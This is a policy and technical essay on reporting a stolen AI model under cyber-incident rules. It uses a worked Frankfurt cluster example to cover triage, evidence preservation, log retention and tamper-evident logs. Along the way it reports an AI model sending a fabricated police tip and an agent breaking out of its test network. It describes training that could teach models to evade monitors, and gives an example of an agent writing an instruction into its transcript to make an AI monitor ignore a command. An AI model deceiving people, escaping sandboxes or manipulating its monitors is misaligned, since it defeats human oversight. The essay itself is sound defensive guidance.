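Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between a client and its lawyers out of court, can slow reporting down. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve lawyers in assessing an incident, so that the assessment is part of a privileged internal investigation. That is sound advice for the company, but engineers may then write less down, and lawyers may have to review every sentence of a report. CIRCIA addresses part of the problem, since Fein and colleagues point out that submitting a report doesn't waive privilege. A rule can also require times, machine names and file names rather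 than opinions about fault, because privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts.

Penalties can discourage early reporting if they punish mistakes as well as lateness, because companies will wait until they are certain. If the law punishes only lateness, companies will report early and correct themselves later, which is the purpose of an early warning. The heaviest penalties should therefore fall on concealment and on statements that the company knew to be false. These penalties also have to be large enough to deter concealment. A company that has spent $100 million on training a model might decide that staying silent is worth California's maximum penalty of $1 million, particularly in the month before it raises money.

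All of this assumes that someone competent reads the reports. In June 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* called CISA's ability to process numerous reports from many sectors a key question. Earlier in the year, EDUCAUSE's *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations* cited staff cuts at the agency and a partial government shutdown as reasons to expect the rule itself to be delayed. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about the states, where an agency with limited authority may collect information and do nothing with it. They want governments to hire expert staff and probably to use outside auditors.

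Croxton and colleagues estimated that their voluntary system would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. For comparison, they put CIRCIA's funding for the 2024 fiscal year at $73.9 million, which paid for a mandatory programme whose rules were still being written.

Staffing at the office that receives notices can matter more than the deadline. If a developer discovers a theft at 6 p.m. on a Thursday and sends its notice 24 hours later, to an office that has just closed for the weekend, an official might not open it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 87 hours after the discovery. With a 72-hour deadline and an office staffed around the clock, someone would read the notice by Sunday evening.

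## Meeting the deadline in the first 72 hours

When a company has 72 hours to report a stolen model, its engineers spend most of that time working out what happened, saving the records, getting the intruder out, and updating the lawyers on which findings the engineers are sure of.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) is the closest thing to official instructions for a training site. Its ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably.

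The agencies wrote the October practices for misbehaving agents, not theft. For thefts, *Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's general advice, which the October practices build on. Much of the October advice on evidence, shutdown and restarting should also work against a thief, though this is an inference.

NIST already plans to revise its general advice. In its report on the May workshop, it warns that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents. In the abstract of his workshop talk (NIST, 2026), he argues that every phase of the response needs rethinking when the target is a model or a training pipeline.

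### Before the alarm

Much of the agencies' advice is about preparation. National Law Review lists severity scoring, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and ways to quickly block or terminate an agent's activity. Operators should also assess risks before a training run, although one assessment can cover several runs. Under the practices, a run should start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

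Drills probably help the most with meeting a deadline. A drill at two in the morning shows whether the emergency number still works and whether the person who answers is authorized to disconnect anything.

### Hours 0 to 3: alert, triage and evidence

Suppose a frontier developer listed in New York leases a cluster near Frankfurt from a compute provider. The newest checkpoint takes up two terabytes. At 23:30 on a Wednesday, someone using an administrator's password starts copying it to a rented server abroad at one gigabit per second. The provider's network monitor raises an alarm at 02:00 on Thursday, which is 17:00 on Wednesday at the developer's offices in California.

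To decide whether the alarm deserves attention, the provider's night analyst needs to know what normal traffic from the weight storage looks like. Failures at this step usually go undetected, because an analyst who sees large transfers every week may close the alarm as another backup. Some incidents set off no alarm. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the incident went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

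The agencies also recommend canaries for catching escaped agents. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. One placed among the checkpoints would help catch thieves too. Touching it has few innocent explanations, so the analyst would have less to check.

At 02:15 she finds no order for the transfer in the provider's records and phones the developer. Triage, the sorting of real incidents from false alarms, requires both companies here because only the developer knows which copies its staff have ordered. The developer's on-duty engineer asks around for 25 minutes and tells her that nobody ordered this one. If the number she called had belonged to a sales manager, each company might have kept assuming that the other was handling the incident.

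The provider blocks the route at 02:40. By then, about 1.4 terabytes of data have left, including 7.5 gigabytes during each minute of the phone calls.

Each company now puts an incident lead in charge of the evidence. The lead needs a list, written beforehand, of what to save and the authority to suspend automatic deletion. The agencies' list, as summarized by National Law Review, includes model weights, intermediate checkpoints, software environments, network logs, and actions that an agent tried and the system rejected. A Mitiga co-founder, writing in TechRadar, objects that the practices' monitoring layers leave out identity records, such as those for login tokens. If a password was stolen, those records are among the first to save.

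Companies often destroy evidence by accident, such as when an engineer trying to help logs in and overwrites traces, or when a nightly job deletes old logs. Privacy rules and a company's own deletion schedule can also conflict with an order to keep everything, and National Law Review advises companies to resolve these conflicts before an incident. The proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

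At 05:00 the developer's storage records show that the administrator's account opened the newest checkpoint at 23:20. When called, the administrator says he hasn't logged in since Wednesday lunchtime.

### Hours 3 to 12: containing the intruder without wiping the evidence

Closing the route stopped the copying, but the intruder may still be logged in somewhere. The developer's incident lead decides what to do next. She needs the agreement of the provider, which owns the machines, and a list of the machines the account touched.

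A running machine's memory holds information that its disks may not, such as the programs the intruder is using, his open connections, and the keys to any files he encrypted. Restarting the machine erases this information. Wiping and rebuilding a machine is the most reliable way to remove an intruder, but it can destroy the best evidence of how he got in.

Investigators can copy the memory first, but only on some of the machines. At two gigabytes per second, copying the memory of a server with two terabytes takes about 17 minutes, while copying the 1.6 petabytes in a cluster of 20,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each would take more than nine days. The lead therefore has to choose which machines to copy, and sensible choices are the storage servers, the administrators' login gateway, and the scheduler.

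If each accelerator costs $2 an hour, pausing the training run on a cluster of this size wastes $40,000 an hour, or nearly a million dollars a day. Work done since the last checkpoint is also lost, unless staff save a new one before they stop.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Close outbound routes and leave everything running | Takes minutes; keeps memory intact; training continues | The intruder may still be inside and could delete logs or alter the model |
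| Disconnect the suspect machines with the power on, copy their memory, then rebuild them | Keeps most of the evidence and isolates those machines | Takes hours; misses machines that nobody suspects |
| Save a checkpoint and pause the whole run | Prevents further tampering with the run while staff search | Costs nearly $1 million a day; the new checkpoint may already contain sabotage |
| Restart and rebuild everything at once | Removes most intruders fastest | Destroys memory evidence; he can return if the way in is still open |

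In Frankfurt, the developer should probably disconnect the suspect machines and copy their memory. Copying the memory of twelve machines one at a time would take under three and a half hours. The developer should pause the run only if the account also reached the scheduler, the training code or the training data, because then the model may be unsafe. If the intruder is deleting files, that is a reason to cut the power immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

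Disabling a stolen password may not end a session that is already open, and it alerts the intruder. Staff often stop there, but the agencies recommend revoking the credentials, rebuilding the compromised environments and removing any hidden way back in.

The balance is different when the intruder is the developer's own agent. The agencies want operators to shut down the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones, and The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. According to MeriTalk, participants at the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, so waiting for an engineer to approve the shutdown could be too slow.

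Stopping an agent also destroys less evidence, provided that its transcript is stored somewhere the agent can't reach. Investigators need the transcript because they can't count on running the agent again to see what it did. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Its summary of the workshop report also warns that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can work through several connected services. Responders therefore have to revoke the agent's permissions as well.

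### Deciding that the clocks have started

Each company should name one person, and a deputy, to decide when a reporting duty has been triggered. That person needs a one-page list of what triggers each law's reporting duty and direct access to the engineers and lawyers. The decision usually goes wrong when a committee waits for certainty or for its last member to become available.

In the example, the provider should count the 72 hours from 02:40 on Thursday, when the developer told it that nobody had ordered the transfer. Arguing that it wasn't aware until the administrator's denial at 05:00 would gain it only two hours and twenty minutes. Whoever chooses the start time should write down the time, the reason and what the company knew, because a regulator may ask about it a year later.

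The table assumes that the developer has signed the EU's code of practice and that the code covers this model. Times are Frankfurt time.

| Company and report | What starts the clock | Start | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: NIS2 early warning | Awareness of a significant incident | Thursday 02:40 | Friday 02:40 |
| Provider: NIS2 notification | The same awareness | Thursday 02:40 | Sunday 02:40 |
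| Developer: report under the EU code | Awareness that its model is involved | Thursday 05:00 | Tuesday 05:00 |
| Developer: SEC filing | Its own decision that the theft is material | Monday | Friday |
| Developer: report to CISA | Nothing; voluntary until the CIRCIA rule takes effect | None | None |

The developer's executives make the SEC decision, which requires them to estimate what the theft will cost investors. They need to hear about the theft on Thursday, even if they can't decide until Monday. If the engineers wait a week to tell them, the company will struggle to show that it decided without unreasonable delay.

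### Hour 24: the first notice

The provider's compliance officer sends the early warning. NIS2 generally places cloud and data-centre companies under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main EU establishment, so a provider run from Dublin reports to Ireland even if the machines are near Frankfurt. Finding this out at midnight on Thursday is a common failure. The provider has no reason to wait for the deadline, since a warning sent on Thursday afternoon reaches officials during working hours.

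CISA's voluntary reporting form of November 2026 is a useful model for what to include in a notice, even one sent to somebody else. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information, which seems optimistic for a theft involving two companies. Anyone can file without an account, but people who sign in can save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA. They send any malicious files afterwards through a separate form, using the incident number.

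The *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, an undated CISA draft whose final wording may differ, shows how an incident reporting form can handle missing facts. People filing a report answer "to the best of your knowledge" and can tick "unknown at this time" for the affected systems, the weakness the intruder exploited and the time of the first intrusion. They also state what stage the response has reached, and a later report includes the first report's number.

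The draft has no category for model weights. The developer would have to tick "trade secrets" or "research and development information", and an official couldn't tell from either whether the stolen file is dangerous. The question on public health and safety is worse because it puts "no impact" and "unknown impact" in the same box, so on Friday morning the theft of a very capable model would get the same answer as the theft of a price list. The developer should use the free-text summary to explain what the model can do.

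A usable first notice for stolen weights would contain:

- a person who will answer the phone at night, and a deputy
- the companies involved and which of them is reporting
- when the copying happened and when staff noticed it
- the model, and any dangerous abilities that tests have found
- whether data is still leaving and whether the intruder may still be inside
- the receiving address and any other traces that another site could search for
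- what the company has done so far and what help it wants
- when the next report will come

The request for help is easy to forget. In this case, the provider wants someone to ask the hosting company abroad to freeze the rented server, and the authorities may not think of this unless the provider requests it. Staff should also avoid sending the notice from an email system that the intruder might be reading.

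The company should mark every factual statement in the notice as known, suspected or unknown. A statement is known if a record or witness supports it, and the notice should identify that record or witness. It is suspected if it is the best explanation so far, and the notice should give the reason. For each unknown, the notice should give the date by which the company expects an answer. CISA's draft has yes, no and unknown boxes for some questions but no box for suspicions, so those also have to go in the summary.

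The phrase "no evidence of" needs care. On Friday morning the developer could truthfully write that it has no evidence of earlier transfers, but only because nobody has looked. It would be more useful to write "Unknown; staff are checking the past 30 days and expect to finish on Saturday", which will still be true if the search finds something.

### Hour 72: the update

On Saturday at 04:00, 50 hours after the alarm, an investigator finds that the same account sent out 600 gigabytes on Tuesday night, slowly enough to stay below the alarm's threshold. If Wednesday's copying began where Tuesday's had stopped, the thief has about two terabytes, which is the whole checkpoint.

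| Question | Provider at 24 hours | Developer at 24 hours | Both at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much left? | Known: 1.4 terabytes on Wednesday night | Known from the provider's records | Known: about 2 terabytes over two nights |
| What was in it? | Unknown from its own records, because the traffic was encrypted | Suspected: part of the newest checkpoint | Suspected: the whole checkpoint |
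| How did the intruder get in? | Suspected: a stolen password | Suspected: a stolen password | Known: someone logged in with it from a rented server. Unknown: how they got it |
| Is he still inside? | Unknown | Unknown | Suspected not, after a search of twelve machines. The others are unsearched |
| Are other customers affected? | Unknown | Unknown | Known to the provider: the account could not open their storage |

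On Friday, the developer told officials how much was taken on Wednesday night and marked earlier transfers as unknown, so the update simply fills that gap. If it had said that the thief had only 70% of the file, officials might have relaxed, and the developer would now have to withdraw the claim.

The person who signed the first notice should also approve the update, because they know what the company has already told people. They need a shared list of facts that shows when each one changed. Updates tend to fail because engineers are busy and nobody asks them for news, or because the two companies send regulators different figures for the same transfer. A ten-minute call between the companies on Saturday evening would prevent that.

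### The final report and the restart

The provider's final report is due within a month of its Sunday notification. A senior manager should approve it, since it will probably admit a failure, and he needs a cause that the evidence supports. If the investigators still don't know how the intruder got the password, they should tell the regulator so in the report rather than settle on phishing because it is the usual answer.

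AI tools will probably help sort the logs, and the agencies have advice on this. People should verify the key facts, and any model used to cross-check them should come from a different family than the model that caused the incident. Using a different model family matters less if the incident was a theft by a human.

National Law Review says operators should rebuild from verified weights, code and settings before agents run again, and test that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work. They should also replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it, after which someone has to sign off on the remaining risk. For the Frankfurt theft, the replay could mean sending a harmless two-terabyte file out along the same route, partly at Tuesday's slow speed.

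An incident during training needs one more precaution, which the agencies call training-safe recovery. Suppose an agent solved its task by breaking out of its test network and earned a reward. Training on that episode would teach the model to break out again. But if the developer penalises only the break-outs that its monitors catch, the model may learn to evade the monitors. The agencies want developers to avoid both outcomes, though National Law Review's summary gives no method for doing so.

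The agencies also want operators to notify everyone whose systems were compromised, including owners of systems that the agent only passed through. Once companies have filed the legally required reports, the agencies ask them to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to explain why the agent acted as it did. Finally, they recommend telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

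### What the lease must already settle

The example went fairly well because the provider phoned the developer within 15 minutes. No law in the example clearly required that call. NIS2 makes providers tell customers about incidents likely to harm the service itself, but an intruder can secretly copy data without disrupting the service. National Law Review advises companies to review their contract terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity, and a lease for a training cluster needs more exact terms on each.

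The lease should require the provider to report any unexplained transfer from the weight storage quickly, perhaps within 30 minutes. Both companies need a staffed phone line that doesn't depend on the cluster's own network. The landlord and the maintenance contractor should have the same duty to report, because a technician's stolen password is as useful to an attacker as an administrator's if it gives the same access.

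The provider should also be able to block such a transfer without asking the developer. If it had done so at 02:10, the thief would have had 1.8 terabytes after both nights, a tenth short of the full checkpoint. A false alarm could interrupt a legitimate copy, but the developer can start that copy again in the morning. The provider will want a promise that the developer won't sue over an honest mistake. Stopping the training run over a false alarm is expensive, so the developer should keep that decision unless nobody answers its phone.

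Someone also has to pay for an idle cluster. If the developer pays rent while the provider investigates, the developer has a reason to restart too early, and if the rent stops, the provider does. The lease can require the developer to keep paying as usual and let the companies settle the cost later, according to who was at fault. That won't remove the pressure, but the engineers won't have to argue about rent during the investigation.

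The provider's network records also cover other customers, which makes evidence hard to share with the developer. The lease could name an independent investigator who may see all the records and give the developer only the parts that concern it. The lease should also specify how soon each side must hand over records, in what format, and who may physically examine a machine.

Each company has to file its own reports, so neither should have a veto over the other's, though they can exchange drafts when there is time. The confidentiality clause needs an exception for regulators, police and other sites at risk. Without one, the provider's lawyers may spend Thursday working out whether an early warning would breach the contract. The developer is listed and news of the theft may move its share price, so staff at both companies who know about the theft must not trade the shares before the filing.

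## What to log at a training site and how long to keep it

In the Frankfurt example, the investigator found Tuesday night's slow transfer only because the provider still had Tuesday's network records. After 72 hours, nobody knew how the intruder had got the administrator's password. He may have stolen it months earlier, in which case the companies can find out only if they were recording logins then and still have the records.

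### The logs an investigator needs

After a breach, an investigator wants to know who accessed the weights, what left the network, which code ran, what any agent did, and when each of these happened. No single log covers all of this, and at a shared site the logs are split among several companies. The third column lists the company that usually holds each log, though contracts differ.

| Log | What it shows | Usual holder | Gap without it |
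|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Which account logged in, from where, and who changed its permissions | Developer for its staff; provider for its administrators | No link between an action and a person |
| Weight storage and key use | Which account opened, copied or decrypted a checkpoint | Developer, or the provider if it runs the storage | Nobody knows which files the thief has |
| Network flows | How much data went where | Provider | Nobody knows whether anything left |
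| Job scheduler | Who started a job, with which code and data | Whoever runs the scheduler | A saboteur's runs look like all the others |
| Machine and firmware events | Restarts, new programs, firmware and hardware changes | Provider, with the contractor's work orders | Tampering beneath the developer's software stays hidden |
| Agent actions | Prompts, commands, replies and blocked attempts | Developer | Nobody can tell why an agent went where it did |
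| Physical access | Who entered the hall and when | Facility owner | Nobody can tell who could have touched a machine |

Most of these logs record an account name, so the investigator needs identity logs to connect an action with a person. Identity logs should cover human logins and tokens, the temporary passes that programs use instead of passwords. The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the October practices for omitting identity logs also points out in TechRadar that agents don't write these logs, which makes them independent evidence.

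Identity logs are much less useful when many users share one identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and only 21.9% treat an agent as a separate identity. If 300 agents in a test share one key and one of them uses it to enter someone else's server, the log shows that the key was used but not which agent used it. The figures cover organisations in general, and frontier developers may do better. One remedy is to give each running program its own short-lived certificate.

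The weight storage log should record each time an account opens, copies or deletes a checkpoint, and how many bytes it read. If the developer encrypts its checkpoints, the system that releases the decryption keys can keep a second log. A thief who copies an encrypted file still needs the key, so his request for it may appear in the second log even if he has altered the first. The second log won't reveal the theft if he copies the weights from the memory of an accelerator that is already using them, because the training software requested the key days earlier. In a 2024 study, RAND recommended keeping the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which also leaves fewer logs to search.

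A network flow record lists a connection's two addresses, its start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way, but not the contents. The Frankfurt provider could therefore count 1.4 terabytes leaving, but it needed the developer's storage log to work out which file they came from. The site should also record flows between its own zones, because an intruder might copy a checkpoint to an ordinary office server and send it out from there a week later, without ever connecting the weight storage to the internet.

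To help investigators examine a sabotaged run, the scheduler has to log exactly which code and training data each job used. A folder name isn't enough, because the employee who altered the training data in the earlier example could restore the original files after the run, and an investigator who opened the folder two months later would find nothing wrong. If the scheduler stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the files when the job starts, the investigator can see that they have changed since then.

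Servers usually contain a small management computer that can restart the machine or update its firmware even when the main processor is off. The management computer keeps its own log, which the provider has to collect separately from the operating system's. A developer that rents the machines normally can't see who has logged in to the management computer.

Door records and camera footage show who was in the hall, and a list of serial numbers shows whether a drive or an accelerator is missing. These records can also clear people. If someone uses a technician's password while the technician is on holiday, the door records support the technician's claim to have been away.

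### Recording what an agent did

The October 2026 practices are voluntary, but they contain the most specific official advice on logging at training sites. According to National Law Review, the agencies want developers to monitor four layers: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools), the host machine and the network. Developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let an investigator reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces (the working notes a model writes before it acts). Agents shouldn't be able to access the logs or the monitors.

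Developers need several layers of logs because a harmful action can look normal in any one of them. ExecutiveGov reports from the NIST workshop that ordinary network, machine and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorized agent actions. If an agent uses a password it is allowed to use to open a file its task doesn't require, the host log shows a permitted login and read. Someone has to compare the file with the task in the transcript to see the problem. But a transcript may show only that the agent started a program, and then developers need the host and network logs to see what the program did.

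NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an operator deletes an agent's test machine after one task. Deletion removes any backdoor on the machine, but it also destroys every log stored there. The machine therefore has to send its logs elsewhere as it writes them, and the operator needs a way to stop the deletion when an alarm goes off.

Even a detailed transcript may not be enough to explain an agent's behaviour. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on a system for recording agent runs, lists other possible causes: the model version, the prompts, the tools, the documents the agent had read, the software environment and the machine. An investigator needs a record of each as it was during the run.

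Complete logging is hard to achieve. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every call through a common protocol for connecting tools, but only about 65% of the evidence streams that the scenarios were supposed to produce. The system's own developer ran this test and had no reason to understate the result.

In 2024 the NSA recommended logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. Developers can mostly do this for an agent's text, but they can't store every intermediate state of a large training run, because a single checkpoint can take up terabytes.

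NIST has not yet finished a logging guide for AI. Its notice of 2 November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, includes monitoring and evidence collection in its plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency may extend its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of its data and forensic evidence.

### Clocks, central collection and separate administrators

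In Frankfurt, the storage log showed that an account opened the checkpoint at 23:20, ten minutes before the copying started. If the storage server's clock had been 15 minutes fast, the log would have shown 23:35. An investigator would have thought the copying started before anyone opened the checkpoint, and might have searched for a different stolen file.

Synchronizing every machine to the same time source keeps their clocks from drifting apart. Companies should also record times in UTC, because the site and the developer's offices are in different time zones. If two machines' clocks have already drifted, an investigator can sometimes calculate the difference from an event that appears in both machines' logs. That takes hours, and the company's first report may be due sooner.

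Each machine's events should also be sent to a central store as they happen, because an intruder who controls the machine can delete its log and a responder who rebuilds it may erase the log by accident. An analyst can then search the store for one account across thousands of machines without logging in to each of them. A shared site will usually have one store per company, so the companies should agree on common machine names and job numbers beforehand.

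Collection software can fall behind. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric lost nothing but accepted only 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. While records wait on a machine, an intruder can still reach them. The intruder may also switch logging off, so the central system should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending records.

If the same administrators run the log store and the rest of the cluster, someone who steals one of their passwords can copy a checkpoint and then delete the logs that recorded it. The log store therefore needs its own accounts and preferably its own staff.

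Ordinary products may not reveal such an erasure. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for recording what agents do and found none with cryptographic protection that would expose later changes to stored records. Having separate administrators makes tampering harder, but one of them could still be dishonest, so some sites will want a log in which outsiders can detect alterations.

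### What existing rules require

A retention rule requires a company to keep logs whether or not an incident has occurred. A preservation rule applies only after an incident, and forbids the company to delete the logs it still has. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers a theft 40 days after it happened, a preservation rule comes too late to save the records from the day of the theft.

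| Rule | What to keep | How long | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-21-31 | Federal agencies' logs | 30 months | Rescinded 22 May 2026 |
| US: M-26-14 | Federal agencies' logs, except national security and defence systems | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | In force since 22 May 2026 |
| US: DFARS clause, May 2024 text | Audit logs; after an incident, images of affected systems, plus relevant monitoring and traffic data | No fixed period for audit logs; at least 90 days after the report for the rest | Binding on contractors that sign it |
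| US: CIRCIA proposal | Existing records of a reported incident | Two years after the latest required report | Proposed April 2024; not in force |
| India: CERT-In directions | Logs of all computer systems | Rolling 180 days | Issued April 2022; binding |
| EU: NIS2 implementing regulation | Logs of cloud and data-centre companies, among others | A period the company sets | Adopted October 2024; binding |
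| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs | At least 6 months | Enacted; these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU: code of practice | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least 5 years | Voluntary; published July 2025 |

M-21-31, a 2021 White House memorandum, required federal agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a paper from Splunk, which sells log software. The Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline for the memorandum's top logging level, as Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), the memorandum numbered M-26-14, replaced M-21-31. In it, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, concluded that keeping vast quantities of logs with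 no clear use had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies.

The new baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, but in an appendix, the highest level that agencies must reach requires only three months of searchable logs. Agencies must also synchronize their clocks and record which identity acted, which data it read or changed, and how much data an incident affected. They can store logs in several places if their main security team can readily access them.

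M-26-14 covers a compute provider only for systems it runs on an agency's behalf. In August 2026, CISA published detailed guidance on meeting the memorandum, and it encourages critical infrastructure operators to use the guidance as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

The CIRCIA proposal would require companies to preserve records such as log entries, copies of memory and disk images, but not to create records they don't already have. A developer that logged almost nothing could therefore comply.

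The defence clause generally requires contractors to follow a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, on their own systems that handle covered defence information. The standard requires them to create and retain audit logs but doesn't set a fixed number of days. After an incident, the clause requires contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days so that the Pentagon has time to ask for it.

India's directions fix how long companies must keep logs and require their clocks to match the government's time sources. Data centres and cloud providers must also keep verified customer details for five years after the customer leaves, which could help an investigator find out who rented the server that received stolen weights. The EU's implementing regulation has a more useful list of what to log, including network traffic, administrators' actions, physical access, and any stopping or pausing of the logs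 themselves, but it lets each company decide how long to keep the logs.

The AI laws are much more specific about when to report than about which records to keep. The reporting section of California's SB 53 sets a deadline and lists the fields on a form, but doesn't specify any logs. SB 53 also has a five-year retention rule, which covers text that developers remove from their published safety documents. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not for training clusters. The AI Incident Reporting Act, still a House bill, would require a developer to describe the attacker and the method as far as they are known, so a developer with poor logs could file a less detailed report.

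### How much storage the logs need

A cluster of 20,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 2,500 servers. Assume that each server accounts for 20 events per second across all the logs in the first table except agent transcripts, and that an event takes up 500 bytes:

2,500 servers × 20 events per second × 500 bytes = 25 megabytes per second

25 megabytes per second × 86,400 seconds = 2.16 terabytes per day

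| Kept for | Storage, uncompressed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 194 terabytes |
| 180 days | 389 terabytes |
| One year | 788 terabytes |
| Two years | 1,577 terabytes |

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, two years of logs cost about $31,500 a month. Pausing the same cluster for an hour costs $40,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. If keeping the newest 180 days of logs searchable makes them ten times as expensive to store, the total rises to about $101,500 a month, roughly the cost of pausing the cluster for two and a half hours.

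The event rate is the least certain assumption. At 200 events per second per server, the bill would be about $1 million a month, or 3.5% of the cost of renting the cluster. Compression would reduce the bill, since logs are repetitive.

Agent transcripts add little to the volume of logs. If 5,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second and a token takes four bytes, they produce 86 gigabytes a day. Replies from their tools might multiply that by ten, to just under a terabyte a day.

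Recording the full contents of traffic on one fully used 10-gigabit-per-second link would produce 108 terabytes a day, fifty times as much as all the logs in the estimate. A site could keep a day or two of recordings and save them for longer only after an alarm.

Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. Keeping a two-terabyte checkpoint from every hour of a 90-day run would take 4,320 terabytes, while keeping one a day would take 180. The daily copies would still help an investigator narrow down when a sabotaged model began to behave oddly.

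### How long intrusions go unnoticed

How long a site keeps logs should depend on how long intruders stay hidden. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. That figure is a poor guide for model weights because it includes ransomware attacks, in which intruders announce themselves, while a spy stealing weights has good reason to stay hidden. In September 2025, Google's researchers described a spying campaign, using malware called BRICKSTORM, in which intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many of the victims had already deleted the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in.

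Delays in the outward breaches of 2026 were shorter but still lasted months. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The table shows how long an investigator would have before the first day's records disappeared, and it includes the false police tip mentioned earlier.

| Case | Delay | Logs kept 90 days | Logs kept 180 days | Logs kept two years |
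|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median intrusion, 2024 | 11 days | 79 days left | 169 days left | 719 days left |
| False police tip, until noticed | 72 days | 18 days left | 108 days left | 658 days left |
| Breach in Australia, until OpenAI gave notice | 84 days | 6 days left | 96 days left | 646 days left |
| Gemini breach, until Google confirmed it | About 4 months | Gone | About 2 months left | About 20 months left |
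| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | Gone | Gone | 337 days left |

These delays are measured to different end points and come only from cases that were eventually discovered, but 90 days of logs still looks too short. A victim in Australia that kept logs for 90 days would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to save its earliest records.

Two years is a sensible period for keeping identity, weight storage, key, network flow, scheduler and door logs at a site that holds frontier weights. Vought concluded against 30-month retention at federal agencies, and his reasons deserve some consideration, but agencies have to collect logs from many kinds of old systems. A training cluster consists largely of identical servers, and storing its logs costs far less than running it. Fingerprints of training data take up so little space that a developer could keep them for as long as anyone uses the model.

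### The risks of keeping logs

A competitor could learn a lot from a training site's logs without stealing the model, because the logs may contain data set names, the settings of each run, and how often runs failed. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024 guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, treats logs and model weights as sensitive information. It recommends encrypting both and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated device for storing keys. Preserved checkpoints need the same protection.

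Logs can also contain passwords. If an agent types one into a command, anyone with access to the transcript can read it. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired a faulty set of rules, his software removed all 14 types of credentials he had planted in a test and left nine harmless decoys alone. But if a password is deleted, investigators can no longer tell which stolen credential an agent used. A developer can instead replace the password with a fingerprint computed with a secret key, so that investigators can check whether the same password was used twice without seeing it.

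When developers use an AI model to monitor the logs, the agencies advise them to assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. For example, an agent might write an instruction in its transcript for the monitor to ignore the next command.

Login and door records also show when employees arrive, when they leave and what they work on. At the Frankfurt site, the GDPR allows companies to keep such data only as long as they need it, and a German works council has a say in technology that can monitor staff. Each log therefore needs its own retention period. A company could easily justify keeping login records for two years for accounts that can open the weights, but it would struggle to justify keeping corridor camera footage that long.

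A long archive also gives an opponent in court more to ask for, which may worry lawyers, but it may be the company's best evidence that a breach was small. The Frankfurt provider knew that other customers were unaffected only because its records showed that the stolen account couldn't open their storage.

An intruder who can change the retention period from two years to one day can make the storage system delete the logs automatically. The top level of M-26-14's maturity model requires two approvals before anyone retires old logs, and a training site should apply the same rule to any change in the retention period.

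## Proving that a log has not been altered

In the Frankfurt example, about two terabytes were stolen, according to the provider's network records. Anyone with administrator rights over an ordinary log could have changed that figure. Intruders usually forge log files after a break-in to hide or fake evidence, according to *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021). The provider might also be tempted to alter the log, for example to make the alarm look later than it was if its night analyst had ignored it for three hours.

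Cryptography can't stop either of them from editing or deleting entries, but it can make the changes detectable. As of early December 2026, sites that use the methods below generally do so voluntarily.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

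hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

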